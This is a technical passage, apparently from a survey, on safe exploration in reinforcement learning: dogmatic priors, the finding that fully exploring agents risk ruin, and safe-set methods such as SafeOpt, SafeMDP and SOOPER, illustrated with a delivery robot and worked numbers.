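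The shares of each group are counted directly, but the algorithms' hire rates are estimates because many of the applicants they picked were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred these applicants' results from those of similar applicants who were interviewed. If an algorithm favoured a kind of applicant whom recruiters seldom interviewed, the researchers gave more weight to the few known results for that kind. This method works only if recruiters weren't choosing the best applicants of each kind using information missing from the data.

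Li and colleagues could test this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the few applicants that strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews than those that lenient recruiters let through, but they did no better. Recruiters never met the applicants at this stage and saw little information that the researchers lacked.

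The random assignment also allows a comparison without that inference, among borderline applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. The company hired an estimated 8.5 percent of those the exploring algorithm scored high and 6.3 percent of those it scored low. The difference is in the expected direction but well within the margin of error. Both rates are far below 27 percent, though they describe only borderline cases.

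"Quality" here means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so the measure includes any bias among the interviewers. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. In that small group, the recruiters' preferences correlated with worse ratings, while the algorithms' scores did not.

The study also doesn't show a company escaping from a trap. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months, and the supervised one had the higher estimated hire rate. One obstacle was that an algorithm could learn only from the picks that recruiters had interviewed. If it picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it got five results.

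To see how the algorithms learn, the researchers altered the data so that Black applicants' chance of being hired rose steadily during 2018 until it reached 100%. The exploring algorithm quickly began choosing more of them, at first because of the bonus and later because the results were good. The supervised algorithm also detected the change, but much later. It had never completely stopped choosing Black applicants, so it still got occasional evidence, like a robot that sometimes crosses the leaves by accident. Kilbertus and colleagues' lender, which refuses a whole group, would get no evidence about that group.

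The company could also tolerate the exploring algorithm's mistakes. Interviewing an unsuitable person takes some staff time, but the company can still turn the person down afterwards.

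## Whether an agent can be sure to learn without risking ruin

A robot that tips over on a hidden kerb may not get a second chance, so its designer would like to guarantee both that it will eventually learn which options are best and that it won't destroy itself on the way. Results about idealized agents suggest that nobody can guarantee both without knowing something about the world in advance. An agent that simply acts on its beliefs can go on avoiding a harmless option for ever because it wrongly believes the option is dangerous. To be certain of correcting every such mistake, an agent also has to keep trying options that really are dangerous.

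### A fear that experience cannot correct

AIXI, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000, is a theoretical ideal of a learning agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives each a prior probability, updates the probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. A policy's value is on the same scale, so a value of 1 means getting the highest reward forever. AIXI isn't pessimistic in the way that MOPO and the lower confidence bound are, because it doesn't penalize uncertainty.

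Even so, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a bad choice of prior can keep it from ever exploring. They call this a dogmatic prior and construct it as follows:

1. Pick any policy that a computer could follow, such as always taking the detour.
2. Define a "hell" environment that matches the agent's ordinary expectations for as long as it follows that policy. After the first departure, the reward is 0 for ever.
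3. Give hell a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary expectations the remaining ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure that any departure from the policy leads to hell, so a departure is worth at most slightly less than 0.01, even if the agent would ordinarily expect the highest possible reward from it. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

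The probability of hell stays at 99 percent even after a million detours, because both environments produce the same observations until the agent disobeys. Young's hidden bit stays hidden in much the same way. If the policy earns a high reward, a lower probability of hell is enough to keep the agent obedient. For example, if the detour is worth 0.6, any probability of hell above 40 percent keeps the robot on it, because the other possibilities add less than 0.6 to the expected value of disobeying.

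An agent with such a prior can get stuck on any bandit arm whose average reward is above zero. When predicting a sequence of bits, it can end up getting a third of them right, while random guessing would get half. Yet its forecasts of the rewards it will receive become accurate, so a designer who checked only those forecasts would find nothing wrong.

Leike and Hutter call the construction unnatural. AIXI's prior depends on a programming language and gives more probability to environments with shorter programs. A dogmatic prior needs a rigged language, but Leike and Hutter know of no accepted test for whether a language is natural. The rigged language isn't very awkward either, since with ε = 0.01 it makes ordinary programs only seven bits longer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof by giving each environment a much more probable twin that behaves identically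 under the chosen policy but punishes any departure from it.

### Why disliking ambiguity makes more habits stable

A general dislike of unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, can also make an agent stick with its current choice. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) studies its effect on people who play a game many times against strangers from a large population. A self-confirming equilibrium is a stable state in which everyone makes the best choice given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs.

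In one of the paper's examples, a player can stay out and receive a fixed amount, say 1.25, or join one of two coin-matching games. In the low-stakes game she gets 2 if her choice of heads or tails matches her opponent's, and 1 if it doesn't. In the high-stakes game she gets 4 for a match and nothing otherwise. If opponents choose heads half the time, she averages 1.5 in the low-stakes game and 2 in the high-stakes game.

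Suppose she has played the low-stakes game for years and knows it is worth 1.5, but has never seen how people play the high-stakes game. If she is neutral towards ambiguity, she switches to it. Whatever she believes about the opponents there, either heads or tails has at least an even chance of matching, so she expects at least 2.

Suppose she dislikes ambiguity and thinks that the high-stakes opponents either all play heads or all play tails, with equal probability. Choosing heads then has an expected payoff of 4 or 0, depending on which is true. One way to model her dislike is to average the square roots of these two values and square the result, which gives ((2 + 0)/2)² = 1. That is less than 1.5, so she stays. Another player has always stayed out and judges each game only by its worst case. She values the two games at 1 and 0, so she continues to stay out and get 1.25.

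Battigalli and colleagues prove that when players become more averse to ambiguity, every stable state remains stable and new ones may appear. Experience has removed the ambiguity from the familiar choice, so its value stays the same as aversion rises, while the value of an untried choice falls. The theorem doesn't show that players will end up in the new states, though they conjecture that ambiguity-averse people stop experimenting sooner.

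It also requires that players can observe their own payoffs and can't use a randomizing device to make their choice. If the player could decide by coin flip in the high-stakes game, she would match half the time whatever her opponents did, so her expected payoff would be 2, without any ambiguity. She would have to commit to the result in advance, because once the coin has landed, she faces the same unknown odds as before. The coin helps because heads and tails are opposite bets, so mixing them cancels the unknown odds. It is less useful to the delivery robot, which has no opposite bet to combine with crossing the leaves.

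Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, finds that the theorem need not hold for players who suspect that all their models are wrong. Such a player may remain wary of even a familiar choice. In one example, she chooses between a certain payoff of ½ and a bet that pays 1 or 0. She correctly believes that the odds are even, but values the bet at only ¼ because she allows for worse odds. The theorem does hold if players can observe their payoffs and, roughly, doubt only what their observations leave open.

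### An agent that has to try everything

The obvious remedy for a dogmatic prior is to make the agent explore regardless of what it believes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were real. In some of the environments it draws, leaving the policy doesn't lead to hell, so the agent sooner or later leaves it and finds out what happens.

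Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine the consequences of such exploration for agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. In the strong version, the gap between the agent's value and the best value it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero. This is a modest standard because it compares the agent only with what is achievable from its current position. An agent in an irreversible state where every action earns nothing counts as optimal, because it can't do any better from there.

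The theorem's only assumption about the true environment is No Heaven, which says that the agent can never permanently secure close to the highest possible reward. Under this assumption, any strongly optimal agent is either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose a robot regularly passes a frozen pond, drives onto the ice seven times, and then never does so again. One computable environment is the same as the real one, except that an eighth drive brings the highest reward forever. The robot never makes that drive, so its experience is the same in both. In the second environment, an eighth drive would be worth 1, but the value of what the robot does instead stays clearly below 1. The robot is therefore not optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. It has to make the eighth drive, and the same argument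 applies to the ninth and every later one.

If each drive has at least a 0.1 percent chance of sinking the robot, the probability that it survives is at most 37 percent after 1,000 drives and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. If the drives continue forever, it is certain to sink eventually. The only alternative is that the opportunities for such drives stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if, after some point, it never again meets a recognizable situation in which it could bring about its own destruction with at least some fixed probability. This would matter little for a chess program, but an autopilot that could no longer crash the plane by any sequence of actions would have lost most of its control over the plane.

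The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it requires that opportunities for destruction make up a lasting share of the agent's time. Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, so using it to remedy a dogmatic prior exposes the agent to the opposite problem of exploring too dangerously. Leike and Hutter had already objected that BayesExp, another weakly optimal agent, has to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

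The theorem does not specify when the disaster happens, and an agent can try something infinitely often at longer and longer intervals. If the robot drove onto the ice on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make only 12 drives in ten years, with a total risk of about 1.2 percent. The guarantee also has to hold in environments that no engineer takes seriously, such as one where the eighth drive onto the ice brings eternal reward. If the designer can rule out that environment, the agent does not need to test it. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and because he never tried, he could not rule out that he was missing a great deal.

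### Assuming that every mistake is reversible

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by considering only ergodic environments, where the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 if it follows a suitable policy. The agent may lose time and reward by trying everything, but it can always continue afterward. A bandit is the simplest case, because the same options are available in every round whatever the agent did earlier.

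The assumption can solve both problems. Leike and Hutter note that an agent like AIXI becomes strongly optimal if it considers only ergodic environments with fully observable states and looks further and further ahead as it gets older. A permanent hell isn't ergodic, so no prior over these environments can include one. When the agent looks far enough ahead, a temporary punishment is worth enduring for information.

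Cohen and colleagues warn that an algorithm that assumes every mistake is recoverable may fail much more badly than one that relies on, say, a slightly wrong model of random noise. Getting the shape of the noise wrong often makes an algorithm only a little worse. But if some mistakes are permanent, an algorithm that treats them all as recoverable has no particular reason to avoid the permanent ones.

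### When staying ignorant is right

AIXI doesn't have the guarantee, so it can stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues give an example where it should. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though there is an even chance that it never switches to 1. Each step's reward counts 10 percent less than the one before. Trying the second action at the start is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give a reward is 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent does better to stop, although it will never know for certain what reward it has given up.

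Nothing in that example can ruin the agent. To see how ruin changes the decision, suppose the robot's familiar course is worth 50 and an unfamiliar one is worth 75 if it proves harmless. If p is the probability of ruin and R is its value, the robot should try the unfamiliar course when

75(1 − p) + Rp > 50, or p < 25 / (75 − R).

If ruin is worth 0, the limit is one in three. But ruin can be worse than earning nothing, for example if the robot injures somebody, and the limit then falls quickly. The last column of the table lists how many similar robots would have to complete the course, with no failures, to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below the limit.

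| Value of ruin | Highest acceptable risk | Safe trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 8 |
| −100 | 14.3% | 20 |
| −1,000 | 2.3% | 128 |
| −10,000 | 0.25% | 1,206 |

A robot that always takes the familiar course contributes none of these trials. If its best estimate of the risk is 1 percent and ruin is worth −1,000, the unfamiliar course has an expected value of 64.25 and the robot should take it. If it can't rule out a risk of 5 percent from its data, a pessimistic robot assumes that risk, calculates an expected value of 21.25, and declines. It may be missing a good option, but with ruin at −1,000, it would take a lot of evidence to show that.

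The acceptable risk also depends on how often the robot will use the course. Suppose the danger is a fixed fact, such as a kerb that is either broken or not, and the first trip shows which. With 100 trips ahead, the robot stands to gain 2,500, and the acceptable risk rises from 2.3 to 29 percent. It never exceeds one in three, however many trips remain, because ruin also ends the income from the familiar course.

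If each trip instead carries a fresh risk of 2 percent, a single trip is worth taking, because its expected value is 53.5, compared with 50 for the familiar course. But over a hundred trips, the expected value is only about 2,320, compared with 5,000 for the familiar course. The robot has only a 13 percent chance of surviving all hundred.

### What a small reversible trial changes

Suppose that, besides crossing or staying away, the robot can test the path by putting one wheel on the leaves and backing off if it slips. There is a 10 percent chance that the path is ruinous, and ruin is worth −1,000. Crossing straight away is worth 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −32.5, so without the test the robot should stay on the familiar course.

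If the trial lowers the robot's payoff by 2 and always reveals any danger, the robot crosses in nine cases out of ten and takes the familiar course in the tenth. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 70.5. The trial is worthwhile as long as the probability of danger is below 92 percent, while crossing without a trial is worthwhile only below 2.3 percent. The robot is as averse to ruin as before, but the trial lets it learn about the danger without being exposed to it.

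The trial can miss some dangers. If it misses a share m of them, the plan is worth 70.5 − 105m, which is more than 50 as long as m is below about one in five. But the trial itself must be safe. If putting one wheel on the leaves can tip the robot over, the plan is no longer worth more than 50 once the probability of tipping reaches about 1.9 percent, even if the trial never misses a danger.

The benefit therefore depends on two beliefs: that the robot can back off from the first metre, and that the first metre is a good guide to the rest. The robot's detours can't support either belief. Some computable environments end in disaster as soon as one wheel touches a leaf, and others have a harmless first metre and a fatal third. A robot with a dogmatic prior would refuse even the trial, while one with the guarantee of optimality would have to test the third metre as well.

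An agent can escape the pessimism trap only if something extra rules such environments out. The designer might start the robot in a region known to be safe and assume that conditions change smoothly beyond its edge, so that each metre is evidence about the next. The robot might also have a reliable way back, a mentor who can take the first steps for it, or data from machines that have already crossed. Any of these can let the robot learn at an acceptable risk, but only where the assumption behind it holds. A kerb under the leaves would break the smoothness assumption, a flat battery would remove the way back, the mentor may misjudge the path, and data from machines with better tyres may not apply to this robot.

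## Growing a region known to be safe, and keeping a way back

If a robot can measure how close it is to danger, it can learn about unfamiliar ground in small steps. It starts in a region its designer knows to be safe, takes measurements near the edge, and moves the edge outward only as far as those measurements justify. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced this method as the SafeOpt algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a badly chosen setting could harm the patient.

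### Admitting a new state

The agent has to stay in states whose safety, a number g(s), is at least a threshold h. It doesn't know g in advance, but it can take noisy measurements of it wherever it goes. From these it calculates a lower confidence bound l(s) and an upper confidence bound u(s), usually with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function from scattered measurements and becomes less certain further away from them. The designer also supplies a constant L, which limits how fast safety can change with distance. A new state s joins the safe set if the set already contains a state s′ for which

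l(s′) − L·|s − s′| ≥ h.

The left-hand side is the lowest safety that s could have, calculated as the lowest plausible value at s′ minus the most that safety could drop over the distance from s′ to s.

Suppose the delivery robot measures its spare grip, the grip beyond what it needs to stop, with h = 0 and L = 1 per metre. At the edge of the leaves, its lower bound on spare grip is 0.5. Spare grip can't fall from 0.5 to zero in less than half a metre, so the robot adds the next half metre to its safe set, drives to the new edge and measures again.

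Suppose also that the true spare grip is 0.6 at the edge of the leaves and falls by 0.5 per metre, so the first 1.2 metres of leaves are safe. If repeated measurements always bring the lower bound to 0.1 below the truth, the bound at half a metre is 0.25, and the robot gains another quarter of a metre. Each step is half as long as the last, so the region approaches 1 metre but never passes it. The remaining 20 centimetres are safe, but the robot can't establish this because the spare grip there is smaller than the measurement error.

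### What L decides

Doubling L to 2 halves the first step, to a quarter of a metre. The region still approaches 1 metre, only more slowly. But many algorithms divide the world into a grid, and a step too short to reach the next grid point adds nothing to the region. The last column shows where the robot stops if its map has a point every 20 centimetres.

| L | First step | Steps to get within 1 cm of 1 metre | Farthest point on the grid |
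|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 m | 7 | 0.8 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 17 | 0.4 m |
| 3 | 0.17 m | 26 | 0 m |

All three values of L are valid, because spare grip changes by only 0.5 per metre. When L is 3, the robot on the grid never enters the leaves.

If L is too low, the robot can classify unsafe states as safe. With L at 0.4, the first measurement certifies 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 metres as safe, 5 centimetres past the point where the robot runs out of spare grip. Better measurements would not have prevented this, because the lower bound at the edge was correct. At a broken kerb, safety drops all at once, so no finite L is high enough. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) give such a jump as an example of why an agent with no prior knowledge about safety cannot guarantee that it will visit only safe states.

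*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) criticizes earlier methods for adding a critical setting of this kind, and works directly from the Gaussian process's predictions. Turchetta and colleagues also did this in their experiments, using L only to help choose what to measure. But this approach still assumes smoothness, because a Gaussian process needs a setting for how quickly safety is expected to vary. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune that setting to get both safety and useful exploration.

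Even with a correct L, some safe ground stays out of reach. Suppose the leaves hide a ditch between 1.2 and 1.5 metres, with firm ground beyond it. Safety is below h at any unsafe point u and changes by at most L per metre, so safety at any other point s′ must be less than h + L·|u − s′|. A measurement at s′ therefore never certifies ground as far away as the nearest unsafe point. However firm the far side is, the robot can never certify it from the near side unless there is a safe way round.

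### Where to go and what to measure

A purely pessimistic agent would have no reason to measure at the edge of the safe region, because the familiar middle is just as safe and probably more rewarding. SafeOpt and its successors therefore use the lower bound to decide where the agent may go and the upper bound to decide which measurements are worthwhile.

Before the robot measures at the edge of the leaves, its bounds there might be 0 and 1. The lower bound certifies no new ground. But if the true value were as high as the upper bound, a measurement could add a metre to the safe region, so the edge is worth measuring. The bounds might also be 0 and 1 three metres back along the pavement. The robot doesn't measure there, because even the best possible result would certify only ground already known to be safe.

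Turchetta and colleagues call the worthwhile states expanders. Their agent goes to the expander with the widest gap between its bounds, and stops once every such gap is within a chosen tolerance. It can stop, unlike the agents in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, because it only has to find the states that it can safely reach and certify.

The agent in Murali, Deka and Baumann's *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps two explicit sets of states. The pessimistic set contains the states it has certified as safe, and the agent moves only within this set. The optimistic set contains every state that could still be safe. The agent looks for states in the pessimistic set from which one step would lead to an uncertified state in the optimistic set. It drops any state outside the optimistic set from the search, so it doesn't spend time on states it has ruled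 out.

### A way back

SafeOpt treats its options like bandit arms, so the agent can next try any option certified as safe. A robot, however, has to be able to drive to each new location and leave it. If it rolls down a ramp that is too steep to climb, it may get stuck even though the ground at the bottom is safe.

Moldovan and Abbeel addressed this in 2012 by allowing only policies from which the agent could recover, whatever state it had visited. This meant solving a large optimization problem at every step, which is slow even for small maps. Turchetta and colleagues found a cheaper way, in an algorithm called SafeMDP. A state joins the set of places the robot may visit only if it passes three tests:

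1. It meets the safety condition above.
2. The robot can get to it in one step from the previous set.
3. The robot can get back from it to the previous set, in any number of steps, through states that also meet the safety condition.

The bottom of the ramp fails the third test until the robot has certified another way out. With high probability, SafeMDP visits only safe states and finds every state it could certify at the chosen tolerance. The proof assumes that the robot knows exactly where each action will take it and is uncertain only about safety.

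The researchers tested SafeMDP in simulation on real height data from Mars, in an area of 120 by 70 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25. One corner of the area had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds and stayed out of the crater. Without the return test, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, it crossed the crater's rim and then attempted an unsafe slope. Another version always measured the most uncertain safe place, even when this could not expand the region known to be safe. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the safely reachable area.

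This rover was much less cautious than the theorem requires. With a 5 percent error probability and the test's noise and terrain settings, the theorem's formula would put the bounds more than a thousand standard deviations from the estimate by the hundredth measurement. The test used 1.4 standard deviations, so the lower bound at any one place is too high about 8 percent of the time, even if the model is right. Turchetta and colleagues explain that guaranteeing safety over the whole run makes the agent very conservative, so they aimed for safety at each step.

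Murali and colleagues ran a similar test on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain with a slope limit of 29 degrees. The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so they used an average of nearby measurements instead. Updating this average takes the same short time however many measurements there are. Their exploration phase took 0.79 seconds and had no violations, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one.

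They also report certifying 1,979 states, compared with 674 for the earlier method. But the 40 × 40 grid they describe has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so the 1,979 states cannot all be distinct cells. The speed comparison doesn't depend on this count.

Local averaging makes the agent more cautious in another way. Measurements from neighbouring cells can differ from the true value at the cell being estimated, so the margin of error never falls below L times the averaging distance, or 0.08 in this test. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, certifying the next cell as safe adds another 0.08 to the margin. The robot can then extend its safe region only from cells with an estimated slope below about 21.5 degrees, however often it measures them.

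### When movement is uncertain

A rover on sand may not end up where it meant to go. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether the journey to a state is safe, as well as the state itself. Suppose a dry paving stone lies next to the steep ramp, and the delivery robot slides sideways one time in ten when it heads for the stone. The stone is safe, and the robot could get back from it, but the robot might slide down the ramp on the way there, so the stone fails the separate test for safe arrival. The method learns which states are safe, but it must be given the probability of sliding in each direction.

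An agent controlling a racing car or a drone may be uncertain how the vehicle will respond to each command. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) keep a set of models that fit the data and apply the return test to whole plans. A plan is acceptable only if it obeys every constraint and ends in a known safe region under all of these models. Among the acceptable plans, the agent looks for one that would reach an informative state under at least one model.

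The agent learns something whichever model is right, because the vehicle either follows the predicted path to the informative state or departs from that path, which shows how the model was wrong. The vehicle must always have a safe way to return, but it doesn't have to go back to the start after every measurement, since it makes a new plan before the old one ends.

### A fallback policy that can take over

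The agent can also rely on a fallback policy, a known way of acting that will keep it safe from wherever it is. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses one in an algorithm called SOOPER. The fallback comes from a simulator or past data, and it may be inefficient as long as it is safe. SOOPER lets a second policy, which aims for higher performance, act as long as the fallback could still take over without exceeding a safety budget.

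Safety here means keeping the expected total cost of a run below a budget d. Leaving out the discounting of later costs, SOOPER accepts an action a in state s if

cost so far + Q(s, a) < d.

Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then switching to the fallback for the rest of the run. At every step of this estimate, SOOPER adds a penalty proportional to the world model's uncertainty. This is the MOPO penalty applied to costs instead of rewards.

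Suppose the delivery robot may slide for at most 10 seconds per trip, and it has slid for 3 so far. Driving onto the leaves and then handing over to the fallback would probably add 4 seconds, and the robot adds a margin of 2 seconds for uncertainty. The total is 9, so the robot drives on. A little later it has slid for 5 seconds and the other figures are the same, so the total is 11 and the fallback takes over. On a later trip, data from the first part of the leaves may have reduced the margin to 0.5 seconds. The total at the same point is then 9.5, so the robot can go further.

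The ambitious policy learns in imagined runs through the world model, where it can do no harm. An imagined run ends as soon as the fallback would take over. MOReL also ends imagined runs early, but it sends the agent to a halt state with a severe penalty. SOOPER instead gives the agent a reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the fallback would earn from that point. If that estimate is 60, the agent has a reason to avoid handing over only where it can find a way to continue that is worth more than 60.

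### The exploration bonus and the expansion bonus

During planning, SOOPER adds a bonus to the reward at each step:

(λ_explore + λ_expand) × σ(s, a),

where σ(s, a) is the world model's uncertainty about that state and action. The exploration part encourages the agent to find out which of the policies it can already use safely earns the most. The expansion part encourages it to collect data that will make more policies safe to use, even in places where it expects little reward. For example, the robot might take a dull side street with a few leaves on it because what it learns there about grip will later let it use the leafy shortcut.

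Without the expansion part, the agent could settle on the best policy in its initial safe set and never discover a better one outside it. Many earlier methods, including Murali and colleagues' algorithm, deal with this by expanding the set first and pursuing reward afterwards. Wendl and colleagues object that the agent then has to learn a separate policy that is useless for its task, and may perform very badly while expanding the set.

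Uncertainty therefore counts against an action in the check that controls the real robot, but in favour of it during planning. A robot with only the check would be safe but might never go near the leaves.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within its budget in every episode and its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks to zero. The proof requires a fallback that stays within the budget under every model the agent considers possible at the start. It also assumes known limits on how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and error bounds that always contain the truth. The experiments used bounds based on disagreement among neural networks. Those bounds can be wrong, so the evidence that this version is safe comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

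In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the fallback policy under one set of physical conditions and then changed the conditions. SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training in all five and did at least as well as any other method that also kept to the budget. In another test, SOOPER started from a pessimistic policy that a MOPO-style method had trained offline on two million recorded steps. It kept this policy as a fallback, without having to follow it all the time, and improved on it substantially while staying within the budget.

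They also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive round three tyres to reach a goal. The fallback came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice the fallback's reward on average, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

However, a limit on expected cost still allows occasional bad runs. If the delivery robot is allowed to slide for an average of 10 seconds per trip, it could still slide for several minutes on one trip in a hundred. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on entering particular states to future work. SOOPER also learns in episodes, with a fresh start after each one, while Prajapat and colleagues' method learns from a single continuous run.

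### Where expansion stops

Once a robot has certified all it can, it may still be surrounded by safe ground. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, examine where the process ends when even a single violation is unacceptable. Their agent starts with a list of possible next states for every state and action, which always includes the true one. It repeats two steps:

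1. Find the largest zone of states and actions in which the agent can stay safe for ever, whichever of the listed possibilities are true.
2. Explore all of that zone and replace each list inside it with the next state that actually occurred. Then shorten the lists outside the zone by removing any next state that would require the environment to change faster than L allows.

The zone never shrinks and the lists never get longer, so if the number of states and actions is finite, the process must eventually stop. Yang and colleagues call the stopping point an equilibrium. At that point, the zone cannot grow because the model is too uncertain about what lies outside it, and the agent cannot reduce that uncertainty because it has already learned everything it can from inside.

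They also prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it rule out some possibilities outside it. Young's example is the extreme case, in which observations of a familiar region reveal nothing about an unfamiliar one, so the zone can never grow. Any expansion therefore requires an assumption that connects the two regions, and in this algorithm that assumption is L.

The team tested an approximate version on three simulated control tasks and had no violations. The cart in the table moves along a line, and the agent controls its acceleration. The last column shows how much of the truly safe zone the agent had found when it stopped.

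| Task | Setting | Rounds | Share of true zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | L = 1.73, the true value | 8 | 100% |
| Cart | L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Cart | L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Cart | L = 1.73, smaller starting region | 2 | 0.44% |
| Pendulum | L = 3.00 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | L = 4.00 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Pendulum | L = 3.00, larger starting region | 7 | 62.71% |
| Unicycle | L = 3.00 | 10 | 95.78% |

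With L only 16 percent above its true value, the cart's agent lost almost the whole zone. The grid probably causes the sudden drop between 1.90 and 2.00. Neighbouring points are one unit apart, so an L of 2.00 allows their next states to be two cells apart, while 1.90 does not. At 2.00 the agent can therefore rule out far fewer possibilities, just as the delivery robot with a high L could not reach the next point on its map.

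Exploration also depends on the size of the starting region, which here is the area where the agent already knows the model exactly. If this region is too small, the first round of data rules out too little to make a second round worthwhile, and exploration ends almost at once.

For the pendulum, the agent found only about half of the zone. Yang and colleagues say the equilibrium itself may be that small, or their algorithm may have stopped before reaching it. Removing every impossible next state is computationally hard, so they used a quicker test that misses some. A better algorithm might therefore recover part of the missing half without any new data.

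All three tasks are small and have no random noise. The cart task has 1,271 states and five actions, and computing time can grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. The size of the shortfall in these tests is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a real robot.

### What remains of the trap

Outside the final safe region, the agent still avoids what it is uncertain about, and so stays uncertain. The pessimistic bandit agent could have resolved its uncertainty by trying the unfamiliar option another 26 times, but once the safe region stops growing, this agent has no permitted measurement left that would help.

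Wendl and colleagues give a more optimistic guarantee, that SOOPER's performance approaches that of the best safe policy. Two differences in the assumptions may explain this. SOOPER limits unsafe behavior only on average, so the agent may be able to briefly visit a dangerous place, while Yang and colleagues forbid any violation. Wendl and colleagues also assume random disturbances of unlimited size, which can occasionally carry an agent somewhere it did not choose to go. Prajapat and colleagues assume bounded disturbances, and their guarantee covers only safe policies that the agent can reach from its current ones through a continuous series of other safe policies.

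Lowering L would let the region grow again. Yang and colleagues advise designers who don't know the true value to start with a high estimate and reduce it gradually until the agent finds a reasonable zone, without going below the true value. But a small zone doesn't show that L is too high, because the surroundings may be dangerous. Designers can also estimate L from the steepest changes in past data. If those data come only from bare pavement, they may not show much about how quickly grip changes under leaves, and the estimate may be too low on the leaf-covered ground where the robot needs it.

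A better-informed L could vary from place to place. Murali and colleagues suggest using local values to tighten their bounds. The robot could use a low L on smooth pavement, where grip changes slowly, and take long steps there, but keep a high L near kerbs. Somebody would still need evidence about where grip changes slowly and where it doesn't.

None of these changes lets the robot cross a ditch to safe ground on the other side. Yang and colleagues note that to reach a separate safe region, the robot would have to start exploring again from inside it. It could then expand from there as it did on the near side, but someone else would first have to establish that a patch of ground there is safe and put the robot on it.

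## Supervised familiarization with a mentor

A mentor can collect the experience that a cautious agent won't. If an engineer steers the delivery robot over the wet leaves, its sensors record how the wheels grip, just as they would if the robot had chosen to go there. A mentor could supply the pessimistic bandit agent's 26 missing tries in the same way. This adds the assumption that the mentor acts safely and goes to places the agent needs to know about.

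### A pessimist that asks for help

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has beliefs about its mentor as well as about the world. At each step it does the following:

1. It finds its pessimistic policy, as before, from the worst case among its likeliest world models. β is the share of its belief that those models must cover, and Y is the policy's worst-case value.
2. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value X of the mentor's policy in that world.
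3. It draws a positive random number Z, for instance evenly between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

In the earlier example, the leafy path was worth 0.9 or 0.4 with equal probability and the detour 0.6, so Y is 0.6. Suppose the robot also thinks the engineer is as likely to cross as to take the detour, and each trip is a single decision. The robot can make a request only when it draws both a good path and an engineer who crosses, which happens one time in four. X then exceeds Y by 0.3, and Z is smaller than 0.3 with probability 0.15, so the robot hands over on 3.75 percent of trips, or about once every 27 days.

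The robot's own driving stays pessimistic, and a hopeful draw leads only to a request for help. If the engineer crosses and the wheels grip well, the model with poor grip becomes less probable. Once its probability falls below 5 percent, a robot with β at 95 percent leaves that model out of the worst case and crosses without help. If the engineer takes the detour, the robot learns nothing about the leaves, only that she is less likely to cross than it thought, so it asks less often.

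### What the pessimist can guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove three results. With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit. The probability that the agent asks for help shrinks to zero. And if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it, even if its designers never thought of the event or couldn't describe it.

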